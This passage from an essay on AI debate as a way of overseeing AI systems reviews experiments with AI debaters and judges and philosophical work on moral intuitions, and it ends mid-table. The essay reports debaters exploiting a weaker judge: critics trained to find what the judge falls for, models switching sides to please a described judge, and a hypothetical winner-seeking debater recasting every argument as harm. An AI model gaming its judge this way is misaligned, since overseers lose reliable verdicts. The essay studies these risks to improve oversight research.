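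A forecast made in advance avoids this problem. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published predictions for 102 positions before the next results of the General Social Survey came out. If a share *y* of the public holds a position now, the forecast for τ time steps later is

logit(future *y*) = logit(*y*) + (α + β × argument advantage) × τ.

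The researchers estimated α and β from past trends on many issues together. The logit, or log odds, keeps the forecast between 0 and 100% and slows the change near either end. If the term in brackets is 0.03, a position with 50% support reaches 57% after ten steps, but one with 90% support reaches only 92%.

The method was first tested by using data up to 2010 to predict opinion on 63 positions in 2018. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points for assuming no change and 5.3 for extending each issue's own past trend.

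The real test was harder because the pandemic delayed the survey to 2021 and forced a change from in-person interviews to online questionnaires, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. For the 60 positions in the survey, the forecast's typical error was 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change. The difference was statistically significant, so the forecast passed the test the researchers had set beforehand, but it did no better than extending past trends. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the positions and explained 13% of the variation in how much they changed.

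The researchers then removed 14 positions connected with the protests over the police killing of George Floyd or the attack on the Capitol. Without these, the forecast was right about the direction 76% of the time, explained 39% of the variation and beat past trends. These figures are weaker evidence than the first set because the researchers chose the exclusions after seeing the results, although it is reasonable to expect such events to disturb opinion on policing or on free speech for people who advocate a coup. The researchers expect the method to do better over longer periods, and their predictions run to 2030.

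Argument advantage measures only part of what makes a position easy to argue. The people who tick the arguments don't rate how vivid or how long they are. In the ventilator case, both sides can appeal to fairness and to harm, since Maria dies if the hospital withdraws her ventilator and three others die if it doesn't. Either position would probably score close to zero, although Maria's side has the more moving story. The score also doesn't show whether a position is sound, or whether a shift in opinion towards the advantaged side is an improvement.

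### Agreement about arguments, and their strategic use

The theory depends on people agreeing about which arguments support which positions. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, compared the arguments that different groups ticked on 98 American survey questions. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between liberals and conservatives was 0.93. Two random halves of the same population, with samples of that size, would have scored 0.94. Agreement was about as close between men and women, and between people with more and less education.

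People who held opposite opinions on the issue agreed less. Their score was 0.82 in the United States and 0.73 in Britain, close to the 0.85 and 0.78 that perfect underlying agreement would have produced. The gap was larger in Israel (0.57 against 0.69) and Brazil (0.53 against 0.72). Vartanova and colleagues also had people choose arguments from a list, which may have suggested some they would not have thought of.

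In AI debate, replacing conservative judges with liberal ones would therefore not much change which arguments the judges recognise as relevant to each side. It could still change the verdict, because the judges would give those arguments different weights. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested these weights directly by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Strimling and colleagues say the results support the assumption that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty are generally more persuasive than the other kinds, especially to liberals. Earlier experiments had given mixed results.

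If everyone knows that harm arguments work, people have a reason to use them for any position. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports seven studies by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues of 3,431 Americans' views on decriminalising sex work and on abortion. Supporters and opponents both said harm was very important to their view. But how much people cared about harm in general did not predict which side they took. Concern for fairness predicted support, and concern for purity predicted opposition.

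In two of the studies, participants read either that decriminalising sex work would increase harm or that it would reduce harm. They rated harm as highly important to their position when the claim supported it, but as less important when it didn't, and then put more weight on fairness or purity. Both Republicans and Democrats judged harm arguments the most convincing to use on political opponents. The researchers asked what participants thought would persuade the other side, which may differ from what actually would.

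These results fit poorly with the theory's assumption that each position has a fairly fixed set of arguments. If opponents of sex work can present an objection based on purity as one about harm, they can reduce the other side's advantage. Strimling doubted that people can do this to any great extent, telling Nautilus that "you're kind of stuck with the arguments that fit your position". That may be true of people, who mostly repeat arguments they have heard. An AI debater trained to win would have a strong incentive to search for a harm argument on every issue, and a judge who heard only that argument would not learn that the position's usual supporters hold it for a different reason.

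## Experiments with AI debaters and judges

Unlike a human team at a tournament, which argues each motion once from one side, AI models can argue the same question dozens of times from both sides. Researchers can therefore measure a side advantage directly. The first attempt to do so was the digit experiment in the 2018 proposal. It shows how a debate format can make some false claims easier to defend than others, although it did not involve moral questions.

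### Lies about digits

In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was an image classifier that correctly identified handwritten digits 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2% and the honest debater's win rate was 85.2%. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so neither side lost because it lacked skill.

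The scoring favored the liar. For each image, the researchers ran a debate for each of the nine false digits and counted a win for the liar if any of the lies worked. The liar therefore always had the easiest lie available, which was usually an 8 or a 9. For example, a 4 passed easily for a 9, and a 5 for an 8.

When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes followed no obvious pattern, as Irving and colleagues noted in their plain-language account. It favored 8s and 9s only when a debater chose the pixels, so the judge's prior can't explain this bias. The likely cause is still the ban on revealing blank pixels, which blocked the best reply to a false claim that the digit was an 8. Irving and colleagues did not report a version that allowed blank pixels, which would have tested this explanation.

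The main version required the liar to name a false digit at the start, and this rule made an even bigger difference than the number of pixels. When the liar could win without naming a digit, as long as the judge guessed wrong, the honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. A debater on a moral question can gain the same freedom by attacking the other side's policy without proposing one. For example, objecting to taking Maria's ventilator is easier than defending a particular rule for sharing ventilators.

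### One position usually wins

Carro and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest experiment on moral questions. Of their 300 initial questions, 250 came from two collections of scenarios, most of them moral dilemmas, and 50 were contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models for their own answers several times, then reworded the questions and asked again. They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently after the rewording, which left 145.

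The four models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They debated the questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with three turns of about 200 words each. In the simultaneous format, neither debater saw the other's current turn while writing its own. Every pair of models debated each question twice, swapping positions, and the judge ruled on each debate twice, once with the arguments in each order. The six pairs therefore produced 24 verdicts per question.

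Carro and colleagues then measured how often the judge chose the same position on the same question. They give 50% as the lowest possible score, so the score must be the share of verdicts that went to whichever position won more often. A judge who flipped coins would score above 50%, because one position usually gets a few extra wins by luck. With *n* verdicts per question, the expected score for coin flips is

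1/2 + C(*n*, *n*/2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹,

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways of choosing half of the *n* verdicts.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the more successful position | Share expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

The 58% baseline assumes 24 independent coin flips. If the order of the arguments never changed the judge's verdict on a debate, there would be only 12 independent verdicts, and the baseline would be 61%. The observed shares are far above both.

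Debater skill also cannot explain the result for simultaneous debates. Each pair swapped positions, so a judge who always picked the stronger debater would have given each position exactly half of the verdicts. Instead, the more successful position won about 20 of the 24 verdicts on average. Something about the positions, or the judge's attitude to them, decided most of these debates.

But some of the questions clearly favoured one side, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a defendant go, or whether a personal trainer should invent certifications. The debater in favour of the bribe presumably loses because taking it would be wrong. Dropping the questions on which a model wavered probably also removed many of the closest ones. The average of 84.5% is therefore a poor guide to cases like the ventilator one, where there are serious reasons on both sides. The collection did include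 ambiguous dilemmas, and separate figures for those would be more informative.

### Belief or ease of argument

Carro and colleagues attribute much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs, but one position being easier to argue could produce the same verdicts. If Haiku, asked about the ventilator without a debate, would oppose withdrawal 85% of the time, and debates never changed its answer, the position against withdrawal would win 85% of debates. The verdicts would be the same if Haiku started out evenly split but the case for keeping Maria's promise were so much easier to make that it won 85% of the time.

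A verdict from the judge before each debate would separate the two. If *p* is the probability that the judge chooses a position beforehand and *q* the probability that it chooses it after a debate, the effect of the debate is

δ = logit *q* − logit *p*.

A position that goes from 50% to 85% has a δ of 1.73, so the debate favoured it. A position that stays at 85% has a δ of 0, and the prior fully explains its record. A position that falls from 95% to 85% has a δ of −1.21 and wins most of its debates even though its opponent is more persuasive. When equally skilled debaters have argued both sides, a positive δ means that the position is easier to argue, sounder, or both.

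This test is difficult to run with AI judges because they tend to give the same answer each time. The four debaters' own answers had an average inconsistency of between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.10. If the judge is as consistent and gives the same answer 20 times out of 20, its log odds are infinite and δ is undefined. An experimenter could instead use the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, or use many judges who disagree with one another.

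The consultancies give some indication of the judge's prior. The consultant argued for one position in half of them and for the other position in the rest, so a judge that always followed the consultant would have scored 50%. The judge scored 77.7%. Even if it always chose its favoured position when the consultant argued for it, it must also have chosen that position in at least 55% of the consultancies in which the only speaker argued against it. That suggests a strong prior, although on questions like the one about bribery, the judge may also have recognised that the argument was bad.

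### Speaking order and the debaters' own beliefs

In five of the six model pairings, the second speaker's advantage in sequential debates was larger than chance would plausibly produce over 290 debates. Carro and colleagues attribute this advantage to the second speaker's extra opportunity to attack and to having the last word.

Part of the second speaker's advantage in the sequential debates could come from the position it defended. Before each debate, one model read a description of the judge and chose which position to defend. The researchers had written the description to conflict with the model's own beliefs. For example, a model that put duty before retribution read that the judge was a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. Models often switched to the position that such a judge would like, but the researchers had told the real judge to be objective. The model that chose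 its position also spoke first, so the second speaker often defended the position that the first model actually believed, and Haiku may well have believed it too.

The digit experiment gives cleaner evidence about speaking order because the honest debater always argued for the true digit. With six pixels, and with the liar required to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won 87.4% of the time when moving first and 90.4% when moving second. When the liar didn't have to name a digit, the gap was much larger, with the honest debater winning 67.4% of the time when moving first and 81.5% when moving second. Moving second is more valuable when a player can adapt its claim to the other's moves.

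The models rarely chose a position that conflicted with their stated beliefs when they had no description of the judge. A sentence or two about the judge was enough to change which moral position they defended, even without training that rewards winning.

Carro and colleagues also found that all four models won more often when arguing for what they believed, which they take as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the models largely agreed about which moral considerations should take priority, and consistently chose the law when it conflicted with a promise, for example. If Haiku shared these priorities, or if the positions they favoured were easier to defend, any debater assigned those positions would win more often, whatever it believed. Questions on which two debaters sincerely disagree would be the most useful. If sincerity helps, each model should argue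 its own side more successfully than the other model argues that same side.

Carro and colleagues separately had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat usually preferred the arguments *against* the debater's belief, rating them as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence. Yet debaters won more often when defending positions they believed. Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human liars, who have to work harder and tell more elaborate stories, but are unsure whether it applies to AI systems. Another possible explanation is that the positions debaters didn't believe were harder to defend. A debater with a vivid and familiar case can win with a few plain sentences, while its opponent has to supply evidence and examples and may still lose.

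### Motions that favoured the opposition

Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found a large side advantage in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, a study designed to test whether language models can tell how well they are doing in a debate. Ten models held 60 debates on six public policy motions, including a carbon market for the G20 countries, recall elections for state governors and a limit on individual shareholdings in social media companies. Prasad and Nguyen adapted the motions from school debating championships, giving each side an explicit burden of proof. Nearly every model argued for the proposition and the opposition equally often, and both debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time.

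Six AI judges, two copies of each of three models, read every debate. They had instructions to ignore style and hold both sides to the same standard. The opposition won 43 of the 60 debates (71.7%). Tabbycat's test for tournament motions gives a χ² of 11.3 for this result, which a balanced set of debates would exceed less than 0.1% of the time.

Prasad and Nguyen did not base their main findings on these verdicts. The six judges were unanimous in only 23 debates, no human experts had checked the verdicts, and nobody could explain the opposition's advantage. These are good reasons not to assume the verdicts correctly identify who argued better, but weaker reasons to ignore the imbalance. Random errors by the judges would have pulled the record towards an even split. The seven debates that were tied three to three and then decided by the judges' stated confidence don't explain the imbalance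 either, because the opposition won at least 36 of the other 53.

The opposition's advantage could have come from the judges, the format or the motions. All the judges may have demanded more of the side proposing a change, despite their instructions. The proposition also had to defend a specific scheme, such as a cap of 15% on voting rights, and the opposition could win by finding a fault in it. If either of these explains the advantage, motions that look balanced to their writers may still be easier to oppose when AI systems debate them. Only one or two of the six motions raise much of a moral question, and ten debates per motion are too few to show which motions were hardest to defend.

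The experiment's main result was that the models were overconfident and became more so as they debated. Their average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 72.9% before they heard from their opponents to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished with estimates of at least 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still finished at 57.1%. The vetoes at Australs showed that human teams can forecast which side of a motion will be harder, although not very reliably. A model that overestimates its chances on either side is unlikely to warn anyone that its position is the easier one to argue.

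### Judges who start out wrong

On factual questions, researchers can check whether a debate moves judges towards the truth or only towards what they already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged claims about the disease, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. Each exchange was either a debate, in which two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and the judge could ask questions, or a consultancy with a single copy.

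| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 percentage points against 4.7 for the other group. The gap arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, an encouraging sign that its benefit doesn't depend on the judge starting with the right outlook. But the two groups were almost equally accurate beforehand, so their general views about COVID-19 had little effect on how many of these claims they got right. The experiment is therefore a mild test of how well debate can correct a mistaken prior.

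After a debate, 61.5% of judges who were wrong but had low confidence in their answer corrected themselves, compared with 33.3% of those who were wrong and highly confident. People often hold moral views with great confidence, so if the same pattern applies to moral questions, an unintuitive position would need much better arguments to win.

Rahman and colleagues' results also show how much truth helps a persuader who has no opponent. When a consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer, the judge switched 74.7% of the time if the consultant was right and 50.7% of the time if the consultant was wrong. The model and the rules were the same in both cases, so true claims were easier to argue for. Both kinds of consultant had access to reference sources, and scientific articles presumably give more help to someone defending a scientific truth. It is unclear what would provide similar help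 in a debate about ethics.

Carro and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with judges whose mistakes were more systematic. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. For each topic, a general misconception made the false statements seem plausible. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with experimental research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words. The experiment included 507 human judgments across several procedures. In the basic debate condition, each person read one debate.

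The researchers also gave the debates to AI judges, without telling them what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
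| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Human judges gained the most from the debates, but they also knew the least beforehand. Most of the AI judges already knew the facts, so a debate could do little except confuse them. It badly confused Gemma, a very small model. Even after the debate, people were only slightly better than chance at choosing between two statements. Reading a related debate on the same topic raised accuracy to a similar level, 58.4%, but this was not significantly better than chance.

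In another version, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either the correct general belief or the misconception. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the misconception. The same debates moved each judge slightly further in the direction it already leaned, and the gap between them grew from 78 to 85 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the misconception rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it was still wrong about four times out of five.

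These results give some support to the idea that the judge's prior explains much of the outcome of the 2025 experiment on moral questions. If one sentence of instruction can decide which side of a factual dispute an AI judge favours, a moral outlook acquired in training could do the same. But an instructed belief is an imperfect substitute for a real one. The judge was told both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if given sufficiently strong reasons, and some models may have taken the first instruction as a request to keep playing a role.

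### Accepting the answer on offer

Some judges tend to favor the first answer they hear. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with consultancy on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In both formats, one model, the proposer, offered a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debates also included a critic, which could agree or disagree before the judge decided.

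Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as it did without a critic. Hearing only the proposer had made judges agree too readily, whether or not the solution was right. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to reject solutions too readily before it read any arguments, and a critic helped it mainly by getting it to accept more correct solutions.

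Elasky and colleagues found that two things distinguished the successful pairings. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones.

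Both conditions are hard to meet on moral questions. A judge can test a critic's objection to a computer program by working through an input on which the program fails, but it has no comparable test for the objection that patients would stop trusting a hospital that moves ventilators, or that being first in the queue gives nobody a claim. If the judge can only accept the critic's word or ignore it, the more familiar claim will have an advantage. There is also no set of known correct answers to show whether the critic understands ethics better than the judge.

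Training can reverse which side has the advantage. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the critic learned during training what the judge would fall for, and its long-winded critiques dominated until the researchers capped them at 150 words or fewer. The cap sometimes left critics without enough space to explain a subtle objection. The researchers think training by debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation by default unless the rules restrict the players. The debates on moral questions, policy motions and COVID-19 all used models without such training, so their side advantages may be smaller than they would be with trained debaters.

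### Panels that talk before deciding

In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges, both human and AI. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the largest gain in the experiment. Talking to one another after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Panels of AI judges gained little from voting, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels in which most judges had started with the correct belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

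In some of these panels, two judges began with the correct belief and one with the misconception, and in others the numbers were reversed. When the judges deliberated without having to agree, a minority judge who had started with the correct belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while one who had started with the misconception switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges with the correct belief changed their minds more often even though they were more confident on average.

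Carro and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may have been more persuasive in these panels, or that models instructed to hold a misconception may follow the instruction more rigidly than models instructed to hold a true belief. The difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for confidence (*p* = 0.22), so the pattern may be partly due to chance. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and minority judges with the misconception gave way more often than those with the correct belief.

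The nearest evidence on moral questions is *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which tested six models on dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others. Each model first rated how acceptable the harm was on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, trying to reach a shared judgment, and rated the harm again.

All six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, though for GPT-4.1 the effect was clear only in groups of three. In personal dilemmas, someone harms another person directly, for example by pushing them to their death to save five others. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas by about 1.8 across the models. The shift was largest for Gemma 3, at about 5 times the odds. Discussion had no significant effect in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch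 that redirects a threat.

The members of each group were identical, so the shift can't have come from differences in knowledge or from a majority winning over a minority. The researchers also checked whether the discussions' emotion, abstraction or focus on harm explained the shift, and none did. Human groups, as described earlier, become more sensitive to consequences. Groups of some models instead gave less weight to moral rules, while groups of others became more impartial between strangers and familiar people.

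A panel of AI judges that discussed a debate about the ventilator might therefore approve withdrawal more readily than a single AI judge would. The experiment shows that the number of judges and the way they confer can change a moral verdict even without advocates, so a comparison of two positions needs to hold both factors constant. It doesn't show that the case for withdrawal is easier to argue, because the copies didn't take sides, had no incentive to win, and were looking for agreement. An adversarial debate could produce a smaller shift or one in the other direction.

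### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have used human judges for AI debates on moral questions. The human judges in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues assessed factual claims, and the moral debates of 2025 had a single AI judge. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a way to run such an experiment. They suggested choosing a subject on which people are prone to bias when they answer alone, then checking whether the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three.

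The number of people and hours required may be one reason for the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a position wins 60% of debates instead of 50%, an experimenter would need about 200 verdicts on that one question, and about 200 people to give them, since no judge should hear the same question twice. At the 11 minutes per claim that Rahman and colleagues' participants took, each moral question would require roughly 36 hours of judging. Each person would also have to give a verdict before the debate to account for their prior. An AI judge can produce 200 verdicts in minutes, but its moral outlook and weaknesses may differ from those of the people AI debate is supposed to help.

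## Whether an easily argued position is more likely to be right

Suppose someone ran that experiment with equally skilled debaters and judges who started out evenly split, and the position against withdrawal won 60% of its debates. It would still be unclear whether to correct for the advantage, because if easily argued positions tend to be right, a correction would discard evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the easier of two moral positions is right. If it is right half the time, ease is not evidence for either side, but if it is right 70% of the time, a judge with nothing else to go on should be 70% confident in it. Nobody can calculate the figure without already knowing which positions are right, so philosophers have approached the question indirectly, by asking how far to trust the intuitions that make a position easy to argue.

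### Intuitions as evidence

Irving and Askell hoped debate would reach an answer they called reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. To reach it, a person starts with moral judgments, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, and looks for principles that explain them. Where a judgment and a principle conflict, the person revises one of them until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. If it is a good method, the feeling that nobody may take Maria's ventilator is some evidence that nobody may, and the same feeling makes the position easy to argue.

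Rawls counted only the judgments people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. A judge who has just read about Maria squeezing her daughter's hand may well be upset. Critics such as Richard Brandt object that the strength of a person's belief doesn't show how credible it is, so Rawls's method could produce a coherent fiction. Its defenders reply that the judgments are only a starting point and gain their credibility by surviving a test against every relevant argument. A three-turn debate provides very little of that testing.

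A judge should count an intuition as evidence only once, even if it is a good one. Suppose a judge's intuition justifies odds of 3 to 1 against withdrawal, and the judge starts the debate at those odds. If the arguments against withdrawal then feel right because of the same intuition, and the judge moves to 9 to 1, the judge has counted the intuition twice. An intuition can therefore be evidence for a position, but a debate win that results from the same intuition adds no further evidence.

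### Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion

The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by pointing out that he had hands. He was more certain of this than of the premises in the sceptics' arguments. In *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, Kelly (2005) discusses David Lewis's definition of a Moorean fact as something people know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Kelly asks when resisting a seemingly flawless argument is reasonable and when it is dogmatic.

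A debater could answer the case for withdrawal with Moore's reply that the conclusion is plainly wrong, so one of the premises must be false. McPherson, in *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, describes a valid argument as a challenge to anyone who dislikes its conclusion to say which premise is mistaken. Moore's reply does not identify the mistaken premise, so it looks like evasion in a debate, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may have no better reply.

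Whether the reply is reasonable depends partly on how many premises there are. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so

P(conclusion false) ≤ P(premise 1 false) + … + P(premise *n* false).

Someone who is 95% sure that a conclusion is false must have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 95%, whether or not the premises are independent. With three premises, that means an average doubt of 32% about each, which is a lot if they all seem obvious. With 12 premises, an average of 8% is enough. A judge who rejects a long argument because of its conclusion may therefore be rational, even if every step seems very plausible.

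It is rational to trust a longer argument somewhat less, because each extra premise could be wrong. But a failed argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the premises of the case for withdrawal are all true, and a 30% chance that withdrawal is still right if any of them is false. The chance that withdrawal is right is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 79%.

Judges are also likely to apply the discount unevenly, because they can count only the premises that a debater states. The case for Maria depends on the premises that using a machine gives a patient a claim to it and that taking treatment away is worse than not offering it. It presents the first as if it were a rule everybody accepts, and omits the second. A judge who discounts by the number of stated premises will penalise the debater who is more open about their assumptions.

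Moral convictions may also be less secure than the belief that one has hands. McPherson (2009) attributes the force of Moore's original reply to asymmetries in indirect evidence, and argues that the reply is less promising in ethics for that reason. People have plenty of evidence that they can tell whether they have hands, but much less that they can tell right from wrong. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* challenges Moore's reply more generally. It disputes the claims that common sense is always more plausible than philosophy and that judgments about particular cases should prevail over conflicting general principles.

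### Where the intuitions come from

Peter Singer thinks that many moral intuitions deserve little weight because of their origins. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he discusses a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it is right to throw a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Using brain scans, Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer argues that pushing a stranger triggers an inherited emotional response, and throwing a switch does not, because for most of human evolution people could only kill one another at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

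Singer gives a similar explanation of partiality. Natural selection favoured animals that cared about their relatives and about those who returned favours, but did little to favour concern for strangers. Maria and the three waiting patients all start as strangers to the judge, but Maria stops being one when a debater describes her and her daughter. Intuitions can also come from culture. Singer suggests that many people who no longer accept Christianity still have intuitions about suicide and euthanasia that they absorbed from a Christian society.

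An intuition with a suspect origin can still be correct, and Singer acknowledges that Greene's data alone cannot prove any moral view right or wrong. He also relies on some intuitions. *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015) points out that his argument for giving to famine relief depends on a judgment about a single case, the drowning child. Singer responds by separating emotional reactions from what he calls rational intuitions, such as the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. This distinction is hard to apply to the judgment about the drowning child, which seems to be both.

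Part of the evidence for this separation has also weakened. Singer noted that people who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer, and inferred that reasoning had overcome their first reaction. But Rehren's later review found no significant effect of careful thinking on such judgments. An intuitive position may win because of an irrelevant emotion, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that every intuitive position does.

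### An argument Bentham dared not publish

Some positions that were once hard to defend are now widely accepted. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote *Offences Against One's Self* in about 1785, when English law punished sex between men by hanging. The essay runs to more than 60 manuscript pages and is the first known argument for reforming that law in England. It was first published in 1978.

Bentham's core argument is short. Both partners are willing, and the act gives them pleasure and causes nobody pain. Most of the essay answers objections. Montesquieu had suggested that the practice weakened men, so Bentham pointed to the soldiers of Greece and Rome, where it was common. Voltaire had written that it would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham replied that population depends on food supply, and that anyone who wanted to burn men for failing to reproduce should roast monks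 over a slow fire. An opponent could make each accusation in a sentence, but Bentham needed paragraphs of physiology, economics and ancient history to answer it.

Bentham didn't believe that these accusations were the real reason for the law. He thought people felt disgust at the act, confused physical impurity with moral impurity, and then seized on any pretext for punishment. If a man loves carrion, he wrote, that is no concern of anyone who can eat fresh meat. He added that "few persons have calmness to attend to" such reasoning.

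Bentham returned to the subject in 1814 and also attacked the religious grounds for the prohibition. Schofield (2014), in *Gloomy terrors or the most intense pleasure?*, reports that England was then executing about two men a year for homosexuality, and that Bentham kept the work private because he expected it to ruin his reputation. According to Rice, in *Stonewall and Beyond*, most of the earliest English texts on homosexuality could not be published during their authors' lifetimes, or were published only privately or abroad. In the terms of persuasive arguments theory, the pool contained few arguments for toleration partly because people who had thought of some were afraid to share them.

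This case shows that how easily a position can be argued is sometimes a badly misleading guide to whether it is right, but not how often. People remember Bentham's argument because they came to agree with it. Schofield reports that Bentham also defended infanticide, arguing that it was better to kill the child than to leave an unmarried mother to prostitution, disease and an early death. Most people still find that conclusion abhorrent. In the 1785 essay itself, Bentham confidently states that masturbation is far worse for the health than any of the acts he discusses, and claims that all physicians agree. To estimate how often unpopular positions turn out to be right, a historian would need a list that included the forgotten ones.

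### Judgments without stated reasons

Bentham's opponents kept their conclusion no matter how many of their reasons he refuted. Jonathan Haidt observed something similar when he asked people about Mark and Julie, the siblings who sleep together. As Singer recounts, most people said at once that it was wrong. Many mentioned the danger of inbreeding, then remembered that the couple had used contraception. Others suggested that the siblings would be hurt, though the story ruled this out. Eventually, many said they couldn't explain why, but still knew that what the siblings did was wrong. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding. Haidt concluded that moral judgments usually come from intuition and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards to justify them.

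Critics have replied that these people may have had a good reason that they failed to put into words. People can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. One possible reason is that Mark and Julie could not have known beforehand that nobody would be hurt, and it can be wrong to take a serious risk even if it turns out well. People still judge a drunk driver harshly when the driver gets home safely.

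An experienced nurse might likewise feel certain that a hospital must not take Maria's ventilator, but be able to say only that "you don't do that to a patient". The nurse could be responding to the loss of trust that withdrawal would cause. The consequentialist persona in the Oxford debates recognised that loss only in a second debate. A debate that rewards explicit reasons puts a position like the nurse's at a disadvantage. But being unable to explain a position isn't evidence that there is a good reason for it, and some of Bentham's contemporaries were surely just as certain as the nurse.

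### Parfit's Mere Addition argument

Sometimes every step of an argument is easy to defend but the conclusion is not. The best-known example in moral philosophy is in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986), which compares three possible populations. In A, everyone has an excellent life. A+ contains the same people, just as well off, and an equally large group across an ocean that nobody has crossed. The second group's lives are worse, but still well worth living. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, and their quality of life is lower than in A but higher than the average in A+.

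1. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have good lives and their existence harms nobody. Anyone who thinks A+ is worse has to say that it would have been better if they had never lived.
2. B is better than A+. The worse-off group gains more than the better-off group loses, and the inequality disappears. Anyone who denies this seems to believe that the best-off people matter most.
3. B is therefore not worse than A, because it is better than something that is not worse than A.

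Yet most people also believe that B is worse than A, since B has twice as many people and they are all worse off. These beliefs contradict each other, so at least one is false, although each is easy to defend on its own.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives a version with a more extreme result. It begins by making everyone in A slightly happier.

| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
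|---|---|---|
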